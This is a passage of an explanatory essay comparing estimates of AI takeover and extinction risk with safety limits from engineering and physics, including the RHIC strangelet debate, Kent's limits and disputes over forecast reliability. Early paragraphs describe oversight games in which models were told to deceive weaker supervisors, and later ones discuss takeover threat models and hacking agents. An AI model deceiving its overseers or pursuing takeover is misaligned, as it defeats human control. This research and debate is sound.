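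Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same research. In *Import AI 411*, he called the results "slightly reassuring" because they suggest that a weaker system can supervise a stronger one if the gap between them is small enough (Clark, 2025). He added that even a dim guard could manage a genius if the guard took a hundred actions for every one the genius took. The researchers' model includes ability and the number of steps but not speed, so this last claim is Clark's intuition. Clark and Tegmark can both be right about the games, because Clark is considering small gaps and Tegmark very large ones.

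Games like these can show whether supervision gets easier or harder as models improve, and which features of a task favour the supervisor. In Backdoor Code, for example, overseers started with an advantage, but the models attacking them gained more from each increase in ability. The games can't give a value for the Compton constant. The listed models span only 274 rating points, so even the 400-point results are extrapolations. The models were also from the now-old GPT-4o generation, and they deceived only because the researchers told them to. The experiments tested single steps of supervision rather than whole chains, in which one error might make the next more likely. The researchers acknowledge most of these limits, and say their method would estimate the real probability only if applied in realistic settings.

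### Limits that engineers and scientists have set

The contrast with AI extends beyond reactors and aircraft. The American code for highway bridges aims for about a 1 in 4,300 chance of structural failure over a typical 75-year life. International guidelines for medicines allow a mutagenic impurity to add 1 in 100,000 to a patient's lifetime risk of cancer. For air pollution from industrial plants, the US Environmental Protection Agency uses lifetime cancer risk thresholds of 1 in 10,000 for people living nearby and 1 in a million for the wider public.

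Limits on lifetime risk avoid most of the problems of comparing different units, because a ten percent chance of extinction within a decade is also a ten percent chance that a given person dies of it. That is 10,000 times the limit for impurities in medicines, which is a 1 in 100,000 lifetime risk of developing cancer. The gap in the risk of death is even larger, because many people survive cancer.

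Engineers have sometimes discovered that a finished structure was far outside the accepted range of risk. In 1978 the designer of the Citicorp Center, a skyscraper in New York, found that it had roughly a 1 in 16 chance of collapsing in any year, about six times the yearly rate implied by Hubinger's estimate. Nobody proposed leaving the building as it was, and welders reinforced it at night.

Scientists have also named limits for risks to the whole world. AI Impacts looked for cases in which researchers considered whether their own work might end the world, and found stated limits in three. Compton reportedly accepted a three in a million chance of igniting the atmosphere. Physicists at CERN, Europe's particle physics laboratory, described a two in 100 million chance of disaster from an American particle collider as a "safe and stringent upper bound". The physicist Adrian Kent considered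 that limit far too lax and proposed one in a quadrillion a year, or less if future generations count. For AI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that his limit "might be as high as" two percent if humanity learned the answers to its greatest questions in return.

All of these limits are below the 5 to 10 percent that the median AI researcher gave in 2022, usually by many orders of magnitude. Five percent is about 17,000 times Compton's limit and 2.5 million times the CERN figure. Compton set his limit at a few in a million even though he believed that stopping might hand victory to the Nazis. Critics of AI companies argue that nothing comparable compels anyone to take such a risk today, since humanity faces no threat that only superintelligence could avert.

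However, the sample is very small, and not all of its members stated the highest risk they would accept. The CERN physicists calculated an upper bound and called it safe, so they might have accepted a higher one. Another group assessing the same collider first described its bounds as "a comfortable margin of error", but in the final version of its report declined to say what level would be acceptable. Aaronson is the only one of the four who considered AI, and only his limit is anywhere near the researchers' estimates.

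AI Impacts also describes how biologists paused research whose risk they could not calculate. In 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms, in case the experiments created a dangerous pathogen. Biologists disagreed about the danger, but they all observed the pause until they agreed on guidelines at a conference the next year. Berg later said that they had overestimated the risks, but that caution was sensible when they had no data.

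In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), former British defence secretary Des Browne uses the 1945 atomic test to argue for a ban on superintelligence. He points out that the scientists went ahead with the test because their calculations had shown the danger to be negligible, whereas leading AI scientists "are telling us the opposite". By this argument, AI companies fall short of the 1945 standard because the estimated risk is high and because they have no calculation that could show it to be low.

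### The plane comparison

This argument is best known as a question about boarding a plane. The historian Yuval Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin popularised it in March 2023. Their New York Times article, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (2023), asked readers whether they would still board a plane if half the engineers who built it gave it a ten percent chance of crashing and killing everyone on it.

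In the plane analogy, the engineers represent the AI researchers who answered AI Impacts' 2022 survey. Half of those who answered one of its questions gave at least a 10 percent chance that human inability to control AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. That question included disempowerment that people survive, which has no equivalent in a plane crash. The median answer to a differently worded question was 5 percent.

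Retellings simplified the survey further. *Video Link*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, records that when Raskin put the question to the television presenter Lester Holt, the programme referred to an "extremely bad outcome like human extinction". That phrase comes from another question in the survey. By May 2023, Manila Bulletin's *The dark side of AI* (2023) reported a ten percent chance that "humans go extinct", and described the researchers as people Harris and Raskin had spoken to. On 30 November 2026 the blogger BrooklynDad_Defiant! (2026), in *Would You Board a Plane With a 10% Chance of Crashing?*, applied the question to Geoffrey Hinton's estimate alone, with the warning coming from a flight attendant instead of engineers.

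The original version is the strongest because it allows for disagreement. Suppose half the engineers put the chance of death at ten percent and the other half say the plane is perfectly safe. A passenger who trusts both halves equally would estimate the chance at five percent, and would still be foolish to board. The original version also states the risk per flight, which suits a danger that may happen all at once.

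A passenger can refuse to board a real flight, however, and the flight eventually ends. In the version Russell gave to Whitworth, the whole world boards a plane that takes off and never lands, and it "has to work perfectly for ever, having never been tried or tested before".

Tegmark and his co-authors express the same idea as an equation. If humans must bring a new system under control at regular intervals, and each attempt fails with probability *p*, the chance that they are still in control after *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the chance of failure is ten percent per attempt, the chance of still being in control falls below one half by the seventh attempt. If it is 1 in 10,000, this takes about 6,900 attempts. A single ten percent estimate may therefore understate the danger if humans have to take the risk repeatedly. It would overstate the danger from later systems if the first safe superintelligence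 could help to control them.

### How far the estimates would have to fall

Ball put the chance that AI takes control of the world and kills large numbers of people at about 0.01 percent, a thousandth of Hubinger's ten percent. Spread over a decade, that is 1 in 100,000 a year, which is below HSE's limit for a member of the public and a tenth of the reactor limit that Tegmark cited. So if Hubinger's estimate is a thousand times too high, a regulator who applied either limit unchanged could accept the risk.

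Russell thinks a risk of extinction needs a much stricter limit than the risk from a reactor. The superforecasters' estimate of 1 in 20,500 a year is nearly 5,000 times his looser limit of 1 in 100 million a year. Even Fodor's estimate of 1 in 200,000 by 2120, the lowest specific figure among the published estimates, is about 1 in 20 million a year, or five times that limit. If an estimate of ten percent in a decade were a thousand times too high, the true risk would still be about a thousand times Russell's looser limit.

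## The view that a risk to everyone needs a far stricter limit

Russell's looser limit for extinction, 1 in 100 million a year, would still allow 80 expected deaths a year in a world of eight billion people. The physicist Adrian Kent argued for a limit at least ten million times stricter during a dispute from 1999 to 2004 over whether a new particle collider might destroy the Earth. The collider's defenders had calculated an upper bound on the risk, but as far as Kent could tell, nobody had seriously examined what level of risk would be acceptable.

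### The strangelet scenario

Brookhaven National Laboratory, in New York State, built the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) to collide gold nuclei. In 1999, shortly before the collider started up, a reader of *Scientific American* asked whether it could create a small black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but that the collider might conceivably produce "strangelets", as Kapusta (2008) recounts in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*. Wilczek added that a disaster was "not plausible". Questions about the collider's safety still spread through the media, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009). Brookhaven's director appointed four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger.

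Ordinary nuclei consist of up and down quarks. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that also contains many strange quarks. Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, listed four conditions that would all have to hold for a disaster: strange matter is stable, very small lumps of it last long enough to do harm, the collider can make such a lump, and the lump has a negative electric charge. A positive strangelet would repel other nuclei, but a negative one would attract and absorb them, growing until it had converted the whole planet into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

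The committee considered each condition unlikely and thought theory alone was enough to rule out a disaster. However, nobody fully understood how such matter would behave, so physicists also looked for evidence that depended less on theory.

### Upper bounds from the Moon and the stars

Similar collisions occur in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space and include some heavy nuclei, have bombarded the Moon for about five billion years without destroying it, though it has no atmosphere to protect it. A committee at Berkeley had already used this argument in 1978, when it spent a day and a half considering whether an earlier accelerator could create matter that would swallow the Earth. Its one-page report gave no probability.

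Busza and colleagues estimated that RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, while iron nuclei in cosmic rays have struck iron on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times. If such collisions readily produced dangerous strangelets, the Moon would no longer exist. But a strangelet created on the Moon would usually be moving fast and might break up when it hit other nuclei. At RHIC two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest and survive. How tightly the Moon's survival limits the risk therefore depends on how many strangelets would survive there, and on whether iron is a fair substitute for the gold used at RHIC.

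Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, assumed the worst case, in which every strangelet emerges nearly at rest. The Moon's survival is then no evidence at all, because any strangelet created there would have broken up. They turned instead to cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into the gas that forms new stars, and would later destroy the stars in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see fewer than about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy. To be consistent with that rate, the chance of a dangerous strangelet must be below 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. Over RHIC's planned ten years, this gives:

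2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁻¹⁹ = 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 50 million

The table lists the main bounds, including the revised ones Busza and colleagues published in 2000, and the expected deaths each would allow in a world of six billion people.

| Evidence and assumption | Upper bound over ten years | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Moon: iron striking iron, at energies below RHIC's | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
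| Supernovae: worst case for a strangelet's speed | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Moon: gold-like nuclei striking iron, at energies below RHIC's | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Moon: iron striking iron, at RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Moon: gold-like nuclei striking iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 (no bound) | 6 billion |

### Kent's objection

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) pointed out that Dar and colleagues' bound does not show, as they thought, that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. If the true risk were equal to the bound, a run of that length would produce one dangerous strangelet on average, which means a 63 percent chance of destroying the Earth.

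He found a similar mistake behind the "comfortable margin of error" in the first version of the Brookhaven report. The weaker of the two results it described this way was that any process that would produce one dangerous strangelet at RHIC would have produced about 10,000 on the Moon. The Moon's survival therefore rules out a near-certain disaster. But if the chance of disaster at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, the Moon would have met one dangerous strangelet on average and had about a 37 percent chance (e⁻¹) of surviving. Its survival is weak evidence against a risk of that size, which amounts to 600,000 expected deaths.

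Kent's main objection was to the standard of safety. He argued that rational people are averse to risk, and that losing N lives is at least N times as bad as losing one. If so, a 1 in 50 million chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. Kent thought the American government would clearly not have authorised RHIC if, say, its radiation were certain to kill 120 members of the public.

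Álvaro de Rújula, one of the physicists behind the supernova bound, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Spread over ten years, a risk of 1 in 50 million is 1 in 500 million a year for each person, 500 times below the level HSE regards as broadly acceptable for an individual. De Rújula had good reason to be reassured about individual risk, but that measure does not reflect how many people share the danger.

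After Kent's criticisms, Busza and colleagues withdrew their reassuring descriptions. They also conceded that there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the danger, though they still considered the theoretical arguments compelling. Kent accepted this as an adequate scientific response but not an adequate public one. He understood that the government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the original report, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the uncorrected version.

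Kent also warned against reading an upper bound on a risk as an estimate of it. All the evidence was consistent with a risk of exactly zero, which is what the risk was if current theory is right. Kapusta makes the same point by noting that somebody will eventually win a lottery, whereas RHIC might run forever without destroying anything. A writer for The Harvard Crimson missed this difference and took one such figure to mean that 600 people would die. When he asked Harvard's particle physicists whether that was right, they unanimously said no.

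A bound still matters for a decision. Kent's rule is to ask whether one would go ahead if the risk were as large as the bound. If not, the case for safety needs a further argument. RHIC's defenders could argue that the true risk was probably zero. Hubinger's ten percent is a minimum estimate of the risk itself, so nobody who shares it can defend AI development in the same way.

### From nuclear waste to one in a quadrillion

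Kent derived his own limit from an existing British policy. For solid nuclear waste, the National Radiological Protection Board required operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it was below one in a million a year for the people most exposed. Kent assumed that a typical accident of this kind would kill about five people. He then asked what probability of killing everyone would give the same number of expected deaths:

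10⁻⁶ × 5 ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ a year

That is one in a quadrillion. Kent thought an acceptable bound should be well below it, to allow for people's aversion to very large losses.

Kent's method supports a range of limits rather than a precise figure, because the result depends heavily on which policy one starts from. HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for an industrial accident that kills fifty people gives, by the same arithmetic, a limit of about 1 in 600 billion a year for killing everyone. This is 2,000 times looser than Kent's result, although both starting policies come from British public bodies.

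The choice of policy makes no practical difference for AI. A ten percent risk in a decade is about ten trillion times Kent's limit and more than six billion times the one derived from HSE's criterion. Even Fodor's very low estimate is about 30,000 times the looser limit. Anyone who accepts Kent's method would have to reject AI development even on that estimate, unless the benefits of AI could justify the risk.

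### The weight of future generations

So far the calculation has counted only people alive today. Kent also made a rough estimate of the lives that would never take place if the Earth were destroyed. He assumed a population of ten billion, a lifespan of a hundred years and a billion more years in which the planet is habitable:

10¹⁰ × 10⁹ ÷ 10² = 10¹⁷ lives

This is ten million times the number of people alive, so it tightens the limit by the same factor, to 10⁻²² a year. Kent supported counting future people equally by citing the Radiological Protection Board, which required at least as much protection for people living at any future time as for those alive now. But the board's rule covers people who will exist and might be harmed. It doesn't follow that preventing people from existing harms them, and Kent conceded that it is hard to say who would bear the loss.

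The philosopher Derek Parfit had raised this question in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). According to EA Forum's *Derek Parfit*, he ends the book by comparing three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to think the greater difference was between peace and the war that kills 99 percent, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

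With eight billion people, the lesser war would kill 7.92 billion, and the greater one would kill 80 million more. Counted in deaths alone, the difference between peace and the lesser war is 99 times the difference between the lesser war and extinction. Parfit's answer makes sense only if extinction destroys something besides the people who die. For him, that was the rest of human history, since survivors of the lesser war could probably rebuild civilisation.

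Kent asked his readers almost the same question, and said that those who disagree with Parfit would have no reason to accept the stricter limit. He thought nobody knew which view most people held. Psychologists have since studied how people answer. Warren (2019), in *We're not great at thinking about the long-term consequences of catastrophes*, reports that relying on gut feeling keeps people from reflecting on the long term. If so, a poll of first reactions would be a poor guide to their considered views.

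Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, applied the argument to every risk that threatens humanity's entire future, which he calls existential risks. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, puts the loss from such a catastrophe at more than 10¹⁶ human lives, even if people never settle other planets. Reducing the risk by one millionth of one percentage point is then worth at least a hundred million lives. By this reasoning, Russell's looser limit, which is exactly that probability each year, permits the equivalent of a hundred million deaths a year. Toby Ord made a similar case for protecting humanity's long-term future in *The Precipice* (2020). Bostrom's category is broader than extinction, so on his view the strict limit could also apply to a takeover that people survived, if humans never regained control.

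Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that such calculations exaggerate the value of reducing the risk. One reason is that they assume humanity will survive for a very long time if it escapes this danger. In one of Thorstad's models, humanity faces the same risk *r* in every century, and a century like the present one has value *v*. Removing all of this century's risk is then worth at most *v*/*r*, which is only five times the value of a single century if the risk is 20 percent a century.

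The same assumption would make Kent's second limit much looser. At a constant risk of 20 percent a century, humanity lasts about five more centuries on average, rather than ten million. The number of future lives at stake falls from 10¹⁷ to about 50 billion, and counting them tightens the limit by a factor of five instead of ten million. So people who think the world is very dangerous may have less reason to give future generations overwhelming weight, unless they expect the danger to fall sharply later, for example because humanity learns to control advanced AI and never faces a comparable threat again. Kent's first limit doesn't change, because it counts only people now alive.

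### Posner's price for the end of the world

The American judge Richard Posner gave future people much less weight. In his book *Catastrophe* (2004) he treated RHIC as an ordinary question of costs and benefits. Parson (2007) reviewed his figures in *The Big One*. Posner valued the loss from extinction at $600 trillion by counting six billion deaths, doubling that number to allow for future lives, and valuing each life at $50,000. He put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10 million a year. Over ten years, with later losses discounted, the expected loss came to about $500 million. Including this loss turned the collider's net benefit of $400 million into a net loss of $100 million.

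Parson shows that the answer depends heavily on the probability and on the value assigned to a life. Replacing Posner's probability with the supernova bound reduces the expected loss to $10 million, and the collider is again worth building. But Posner's $50,000 per life is far below the few million dollars that economists normally use, because he cut the value a hundredfold for risks smaller than one in a million. Parson found none of his reasons for the cut persuasive. With a conventional value, the expected loss would be 40 to 100 times as large. Even at the supernova bound, it would be between $400 million and $1 billion, enough to cancel the collider's whole net benefit.

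Cost-benefit analysis that gives lives their usual monetary value supports Kent's judgement that the supernova bound was not reassuring enough by itself, even if it counts no more future people than there are people alive. Parson doubted that such calculations would settle anything, because every number in them is so uncertain. He thought the real conflict was between prudence and the pursuit of knowledge and power.

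### Whether any activity could meet the limit

A common objection is that a limit of one in a quadrillion would halt much of human activity. Martin and Pindyck (2014), in *Averting Catastrophes*, give economic grounds for a related worry. Society faces many possible catastrophes at once, so it may be unwise to avert all of them even if averting each would be worth the cost on its own. A limit that seems affordable for one collider could therefore be ruinously expensive if applied to every conceivable disaster.

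Kent replied that critics should first name the activities his limit would wrongly prevent. He thought scientists could in some cases reduce the risk much further than they had tried to. At Brookhaven, for example, they could have done more theoretical work and run cautious preliminary experiments before operating the collider at full power. He accepted that some interesting experiments might never take place. His reply is convincing for colliders, where the feared mechanism is specific and physicists can study it, but weaker for activities such as keeping nuclear weapons, which carry a risk far above one in a quadrillion and which governments believe they need.

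Some people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a looser standard, the "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk of extinction if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. Kent put that natural risk at about one in a billion a year, which matches the stricter end of Russell's range. He saw no reason why an unavoidable danger should excuse an avoidable one. He wrote that everyone alive will die within about 120 years, but that nobody would accept this as a defence from an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year. Most published estimates of the risk from AI are far above even this looser limit. The superforecasters' median for extinction, 1 in 20,500 a year, is about 50,000 times too high.

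Kent partly accepted another criticism, that his limits ignore benefits. A discovery at RHIC might one day save many lives, and even a small chance of that could outweigh a far smaller chance of catastrophe. But anyone who argues this way must claim that the risk is worth taking, whereas RHIC's defenders had called it negligible.

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody could show that an activity meets the limit. Kent himself supplied much of the evidence for this objection. Kent (2000) explains in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that no bound follows from observations alone, because each also relies on assumptions about physics. If only collisions between two gold-like nuclei produce dangerous strangelets, none of the bounds from the Moon holds. If strangelets last for more than a millionth of a second but less than a million years, those formed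 at RHIC could destroy the Earth, yet almost all of those formed in space would decay before reaching a star. To establish a bound of one in a quadrillion, physicists would need to be at least that confident in every assumption behind it, and the chance of an error in the argument is surely larger than that.

If permission depends on meeting Kent's limit, the limit therefore effectively bans anything that could conceivably cause extinction, unless theory rules that out altogether. Most physicists believed that theory ruled it out for strangelets. For AI, AI Impacts notes that the theory of intelligence lacks a foundation as strong as that of nuclear physics.

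## The view that takeover estimates cannot be held against engineering thresholds

Without such a theory, nobody can calculate the chance of an AI takeover in the way engineers calculate the chance of an accident. Engineers often use probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the failure rates of parts along each sequence of failures that could end in disaster. Suppose a plant's main cooling pump breaks down once in ten years, and each of its two backup pumps fails to start once in a hundred attempts. If these failures are independent, the yearly chance that all three pumps fail together is:

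0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

Nobody has to wait 100,000 years to learn this, because technicians can start a backup pump a few thousand times and count the failures.

A takeover has no such parts to test. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that developers create an AI model through a training process that adjusts billions of internal settings until the model performs well, rather than by assembling components they understand. The developers have no complete blueprint of the result. There is also no past takeover to learn from. Critics of the comparison conclude that dividing a takeover estimate by a limit from aviation or nuclear power gives a meaningless ratio, because the engineering figure is based on tests and the takeover estimate on opinion.

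### The case against using the estimates

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make this case most fully in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They know of only three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right, and think none of them works for estimates of extinction caused by AI.

A forecaster can estimate a risk from past cases, as a car insurer does with the accident records of similar drivers. The choice of which drivers to count might change the insurer's estimate by 20 percent, but the estimate would still be accurate enough for business. For AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution as similar cases, but Narayanan and Kapoor think these provide no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of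 it.

A forecaster can also calculate a risk from theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to work out how the frequency falls as size increases. AI risk depends on technological progress and how people govern it, and no comparable model of these exists.

That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They object to governments using these figures to justify restrictions, but not to forecasting as an academic activity, and they largely accept that a unique event can have a probability. They argue that a government owes people reasons when it limits what they may build, and that a number nobody can explain is not a reason. They kept this position in a longer 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*,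 which recommends policies that do good, or at least no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

Speakers and listeners can take the same figure differently. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people inside an AI company can use a ten percent estimate as "shorthand for enormous uncertainty", while the public takes it as something like a crash rate.

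### Doubts about how it would happen

Other critics object that the estimates do not specify what would go wrong. Sebastian Benthall, who builds software for modelling large social systems, responded to the September 2026 controversy in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*. He defines risk as the probability of a hazard multiplied by the value of what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is. In his view, warnings about AI leave all three vague. If AI helped someone design a virus that killed everyone, the direct hazard would be the virus. Biologists would have to judge whether such a virus is possible, and if it is, somebody might eventually make it without AI. Estimates of this danger therefore depend on facts that AI researchers are not trained to establish.

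The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks Hubinger's warning is really about one narrow kind of system. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he describes programs that repeatedly prompt a language model for the next action and then carry it out. He describes them as having hacking tools and few restrictions, and running for days without human supervision. A day later, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he added that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible.

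Newport is also forecasting an unprecedented technology when he says such machines are "many, many key technical innovations" away, and he offers no more data for this than Hubinger offered for ten percent. Axios reported that in a single year AI had made large advances in autonomy, hacking and speeding up AI research. Despite his doubts, Newport calls the companies' experiments negligent and wants outside intervention to stop them, so his case for restraint does not depend on anyone's estimate of extinction.

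Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American policy research institute RAND, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to look for a way AI could kill every human being. He described the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). The team concluded that nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors, even if AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in existence. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave over 800,000 alive. A combination of diseases could come close to killing everyone, but AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. The team also found that a few hundred megatons of the most powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable.

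Vermeer's team thought none of this could happen by accident. An AI would need to aim for human extinction, gain control of the necessary weapons or factories, get human help while hiding its purpose, and keep operating after society collapsed. The team was sceptical of the usual forecasts of 0 to 10 percent by 2100 but did not rule extinction out.

Vermeer's analysis makes extinction look harder to cause than many people assume, but it has much less bearing on takeover. A reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, points out that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people in a country of nine million, or roughly one in 8,000. An AI that had gained lasting control could cause extinction later, by any means and over any period. Someone who accepts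 Vermeer's findings might therefore lower an extinction estimate like Hubinger's without changing an estimate of takeover.

### Probability as a degree of belief

Much of this dispute is about what a probability is. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, distinguish two meanings. On the frequentist account, a probability is how often something happens when the same conditions recur. On the Bayesian account, it is how strongly a person believes something will happen, which they revise as evidence comes in. An event that has never happened has no observed frequency, but people can still have stronger or weaker beliefs about it. Beard and colleagues add that anyone who states such a belief must give reasons for it, so that others can challenge them.

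The philosopher Huw Price thinks the contrast with engineering is only one of degree. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) discusses the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the shuttle's booster rockets, warned that rubber seals might fail in the cold. They had no large statistical trials to cite, and managers overruled them. The seals failed and all seven crew members died. Price argues that risk managers often have to use imprecise and disputed probabilities drawn from experts' judgement. They can't avoid this when a choice has to be made, because doing nothing is also a choice.

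Uncertainty about a figure does not make the risk small either. Suppose someone thinks there is a nine in ten chance that the pessimists are confused and the risk of takeover is only 1 in 10,000, and a one in ten chance that they are right and it is 50 percent. The overall probability is:

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.05

This person thinks the danger is probably negligible but should act on a risk of five percent. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in a contest on forecasting AI, Alex Bates warns that averages can mislead when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6 percent, and he thinks the risk is more likely than not to be below 3 percent. His warning is useful for judging how large the risk most likely is, but in a single decision that affects everyone, expected deaths depend on the average,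 which includes the unlikely but very dangerous cases.

Some researchers have also tried to supply the past cases that Narayanan and Kapoor say are missing. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected figures on animal species that died out after humans arrived, earlier inventions that seemed threatening, and products with serious defects. His estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which cases he used and how he combined them. His estimates of the share of humanity's resources that AI would control ranged from 5 to 60 percent. The second measure is closer to takeover, although AI might control resources in ways that people welcomed.

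Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and dependent on subjective choices, and its wide range supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that past cases can't give a precise answer. But even the low end of the range, a 1 in 10,000 chance by 2070, is about 1 in 470,000 a year, more than 200 times the looser limit Russell proposes for extinction.

### How well engineering estimates held up

The record of engineering figures matters if they are to be the standard of reliability. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power plants. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the method but found that the study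 had greatly understated its uncertainty. The reviewers could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

The method survived because it could identify which failures mattered most, even where its estimates of their frequency, and so of the total risk, were doubtful. Rasmussen's team had found that small coolant leaks and operator errors contributed heavily to the danger, and both played a part in the accident at Three Mile Island two months after the commission's decision.

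The space shuttle is a clearer test because NASA flew it often enough for its record to be meaningful. NASA's managers told the commission investigating the Challenger disaster that they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission, found that engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 per launch, as Price recounts. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, which is about one loss every 68 flights.

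Feynman reported the engineers' estimate after Challenger was lost, so hindsight may have helped them. The 110 flights after Challenger are a fairer test, and NASA lost one shuttle during them. At the engineers' rate, the expected number of losses was 1.1. At the managers' rate, the chance of losing even one shuttle was about 1 in 900. The engineers' estimate was less official but far more accurate. However, they had experience with real rockets, and nobody has experience with superintelligent AI.

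Estimates based on a formal model can also disagree widely. Two groups of scientists estimated the chance that research on dangerous influenza viruses would start a global pandemic. Both used the same simple model, in which a laboratory worker becomes infected and the infection then gets past the safeguards. Beard and colleagues report that the two groups' estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million. LeCun's estimate for AI and the highest published ones differ by a factor of about 10,000. It is therefore inconsistent to dismiss AI forecasts only because they disagree widely while trusting every calculation based on a model.

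Aviation is different because its estimates can be checked against a steady supply of results. Price puts traffic at about 100,000 commercial flights a day and assumes about three serious accidents a year. If engineers had badly misjudged a common type of failure, crashes would soon reveal it. AI companies have a little comparable evidence for ordinary systems. According to Newport, OpenAI checked tens of millions of records of coding agents and found no high-severity incidents. Even ten million clean records would imply a rate below about 3 in 10 million, with 95 percent confidence. But the agents behind the attacks on the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 had hacking tools and fewer restrictions. A failure rate measured under one set of conditions did not hold under another, and it would be even less reliable for systems much more capable than today's.

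### Whether forecasters have earned trust

A forecaster who can't explain an estimate might still earn trust through a good record. Researchers judge the record by its calibration, which means that about 20 percent of the events given a 20 percent chance should happen. Trained forecasters have done well on elections and international politics over short periods. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this but argue that such a record is no evidence of skill at predicting AI takeover, much as success with elections would not make someone credible on the date of an alien landing.

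Narayanan and Kapoor also show that ordinary scoring can't detect a habit of exaggerating rare dangers. Two forecasters might both know the true probability of every event, but one always reports it while the other never goes below one percent, even for dangers of one in a million. Under the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and what happened, the second forecaster loses only 0.01², or 0.0001, each time a very rare event fails to occur. Chance variation in the other scores hides a penalty this small. They calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to show with 95 percent confidence that the first forecaster is better. Under the logarithmic score, another common rule, it would take about a hundred million.

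Under the logarithmic score, anyone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so unsure forecasters have a reason to choose the higher end of their range. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect other upward biases. People may enter AI research because they already believe AI will change the world, and forecasting attracts many people who worry about extinction.

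Some evidence suggests an error in the other direction. In the 2022 tournament, both experts and superforecasters gave low probabilities to AI advances that soon took place. This counts against the idea that forecasters exaggerate everything about AI, though it doesn't show that they underestimated takeover, since faster progress might also bring better safety methods.

The tournament also tested whether debate would bring forecasts closer together. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another and could win money for doing so, but "few minds were changed", according to its report. At the end, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 still ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent, while three quarters of the superforecasters gave one percent or less. In the later project with 22 people who disagreed about AI, the concerned and sceptical groups' estimates still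 differed by a factor of about 170, and the organisers traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went beyond AI.

The two sides still disagreed after months of discussion, which is the best evidence for the reliability objection. If either side had strong evidence, it should have moved the other. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that future agreement would not settle the matter either, because forecasters who have seen the published medians may stay close to them.

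### When the argument itself may be wrong

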